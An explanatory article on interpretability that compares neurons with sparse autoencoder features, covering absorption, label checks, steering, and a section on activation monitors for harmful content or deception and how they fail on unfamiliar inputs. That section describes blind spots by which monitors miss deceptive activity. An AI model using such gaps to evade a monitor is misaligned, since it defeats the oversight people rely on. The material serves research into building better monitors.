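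Neurons with one meaning are also compatible with both attributes and prototypes, since such a neuron could represent either "striped" or "zebra". Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. This finding is more relevant to the dispute, and is evidence against storing each fact in a single dedicated neuron.

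How sparse the neurons' code is depends on the measure. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the most active 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of one model's layers, and its prediction loss rose by 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number of neurons needed for each word or word piece rose about twentyfold, but the share needed fell from 37.9 per cent to 21.5 per cent, which is still far from a local code.

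Other studies still favour learned features. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, measured how easily units and their combinations can be told apart, and neurons scored lower than autoencoder features. Their "neurons" are the coordinates of the representation that an autoencoder rebuilds, whereas Shone and Dunlap studied the hidden neurons that write to it, so both results can be right. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained identical image networks from different starting points and found that, in the deeper layers, autoencoder features matched better across networks than neurons did.

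Hu and colleagues also compared features with an expert-compiled dictionary of elementary meanings. A few features matched one of these meanings, but most meanings were spread over several features in different layers. So even a code made of attributes may not have one unit for each attribute people would name.

### Checking a label

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. This method cannot distinguish a "striped" feature from a "zebra" feature if zebras have the boldest stripes in the data, because zebras will activate both most strongly.

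Other inputs do separate them. The next table uses the three animal attributes from earlier, but gives wasps and eagle-owls fainter stripes than zebras (0.8 instead of 1). The middle column shows the output of a direction-tuned "zebra" feature, which subtracts the average of the eight animals from each input and projects the result onto the typical zebra.

| Input | "Striped" direction | "Zebra" direction | Gaussian zebra prototype |
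|---|---|---|---|
| Typical zebra | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Horse | 0 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Wasp | 0.8 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Eagle-owl | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Zebra with stripes twice as bold | 2 | 2.89 | 0.61 |

Weak activations are the easiest evidence to collect, and they distinguish the "striped" feature from the zebra features. The "striped" feature responds to wasps but not to horses, while both kinds of zebra feature respond more to horses than to wasps. A researcher should therefore sample inputs from the whole range of a feature's activity. The exaggerated zebra then distinguishes the two kinds of zebra feature, because only the Gaussian unit responds less to it than to a typical zebra. The design of an ordinary autoencoder already determines which kind its features are, but this test is useful for neurons and for features that compete.

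Near misses are inputs that fit the label in all but one respect. A plain horse is a near miss for "zebra", and a spotted animal is one for "striped". If the feature responds as strongly to near misses as to inputs that fit the label, the label is too narrow. Recombined inputs, such as a striped car, matter most when the data contain few natural examples like the wasp.

Because of absorption, researchers also need to check inputs where the feature is inactive. The "striped" feature in the absorbed pair would pass the test with the wasp and the car, and only a zebra would reveal that it misses some striped things. To find such gaps, researchers have to collect examples of the property without using the feature, for instance with labels, and see which ones it misses. Chanin and colleagues observe that most work on autoencoders has looked mainly at the strongest activations. In their tests,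 the features of very sparse autoencoders tended to be rarely wrong when active but to miss many examples, while those of denser autoencoders tended to miss fewer examples but to be wrong more often when active.

### Steering

Researchers steer a model by changing its internal activity and observing how its output changes. With an autoencoder, they usually add a multiple of a feature's decoder direction. If the feature represents an attribute, this should add the same property to many different inputs, and a larger multiple should strengthen it. If the feature represents a whole category, this should also add the category's other properties, so adding "zebra" to a description of a car might produce an animal instead of a striped car.

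If a concept is a point or a place on a curve, the amount added matters, because the activity should move to that place and stop. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle. Adding the vector for Thursday to the vector for Wednesday moves the activity only halfway round to Thursday and puts it 1.8 times as far from the centre as any day. Adding three times the Thursday vector instead brings the activity to about 12 degrees from Thursday, but 3.7 times as far out. Adding the Thursday vector and subtracting the Wednesday vector moves it exactly to Thursday.

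Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B by moving between its average representations of different days, colours or temperatures, and its output changed smoothly and predictably. They suggest that steering with a single feature often fails because it pushes the model's activity off the curve on which these representations lie. This supports treating such values as positions on a curve, but other concepts may not work the same way.

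Absorption also makes a property harder to remove. Switching off the "striped" feature doesn't change the representation of a zebra, because that feature is already inactive. The "zebra" feature still encodes the stripes, and removing them requires subtracting the stripe direction itself.

Neurons are an alternative to sparse autoencoder features that needs no extra training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that adding the output vectors of selected neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did.

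### Monitoring new kinds of input

A monitor that checks a model's activity for signs of, for example, harmful content or deception will eventually receive inputs unlike any in the data used to build it. Direction-tuned and locally tuned units should then fail in opposite ways. A direction-tuned unit is active on one side of a boundary, however far away the input is. It can detect its attribute in a new category, but it can also raise false alarms in regions where it had no examples. A locally tuned unit is inactive far from its prototype, so it will raise few false alarms there but miss real cases.

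Suppose text in an unfamiliar language lies ten units away from all earlier inputs, in a direction that never varied before. If a direction-tuned unit with b = 0 has a weight of only 0.1 along that direction, the new language raises its activity by 1, as much as its attribute would at full strength. A Gaussian unit with σ = 1 has practically zero activity, whether or not the attribute is present. Zhang and colleagues draw the corresponding distinction between separating a concept from the other examples in the data and fitting it closely in the whole space. A feature can separate the concept perfectly and still be active across large regions that contained no data, where its activity on new inputs means little.

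Because of absorption, a feature for deception could also fail to activate on a familiar kind of deception that has its own feature, such as a common type of scam. Monitoring the narrower features as well would help, but only if the researchers know which ones they are.

The standard alternative is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's activity whose weights are learned from labelled examples. Chanin and colleagues found that the best-matching features in every autoencoder they tested were worse than probes at identifying a word's first letter. They tested both on held-out words of the same kind as the training words, so the comparison measures how well each recognises new members of known categories. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than searches for keywords or similar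 text.

A method that does better on familiar data may not do better when the inputs change. A probe uses whatever separates its labelled examples. If all the harmful texts in its training set are short, it may partly learn to detect short texts and then fail on long ones. An autoencoder learns its features without those labels, so its training can't introduce this error, but a researcher who uses the same examples to select features can. The features also miss some concepts that a probe could detect.

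A fair comparison under such a shift would choose the features and train the probe on one kind of text, then test both on another. It would count false alarms and misses separately, because the total number of errors would not distinguish a unit that responds too widely from one that is too local. It would also check whether the misses occur where a more specific feature is active, which would suggest absorption, or on text unlike any in the training data.

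The same caution applies to descriptions of neurons. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one aim of interpretability is to predict what models will do in untested situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text serves that aim only if it also holds on unusual text.
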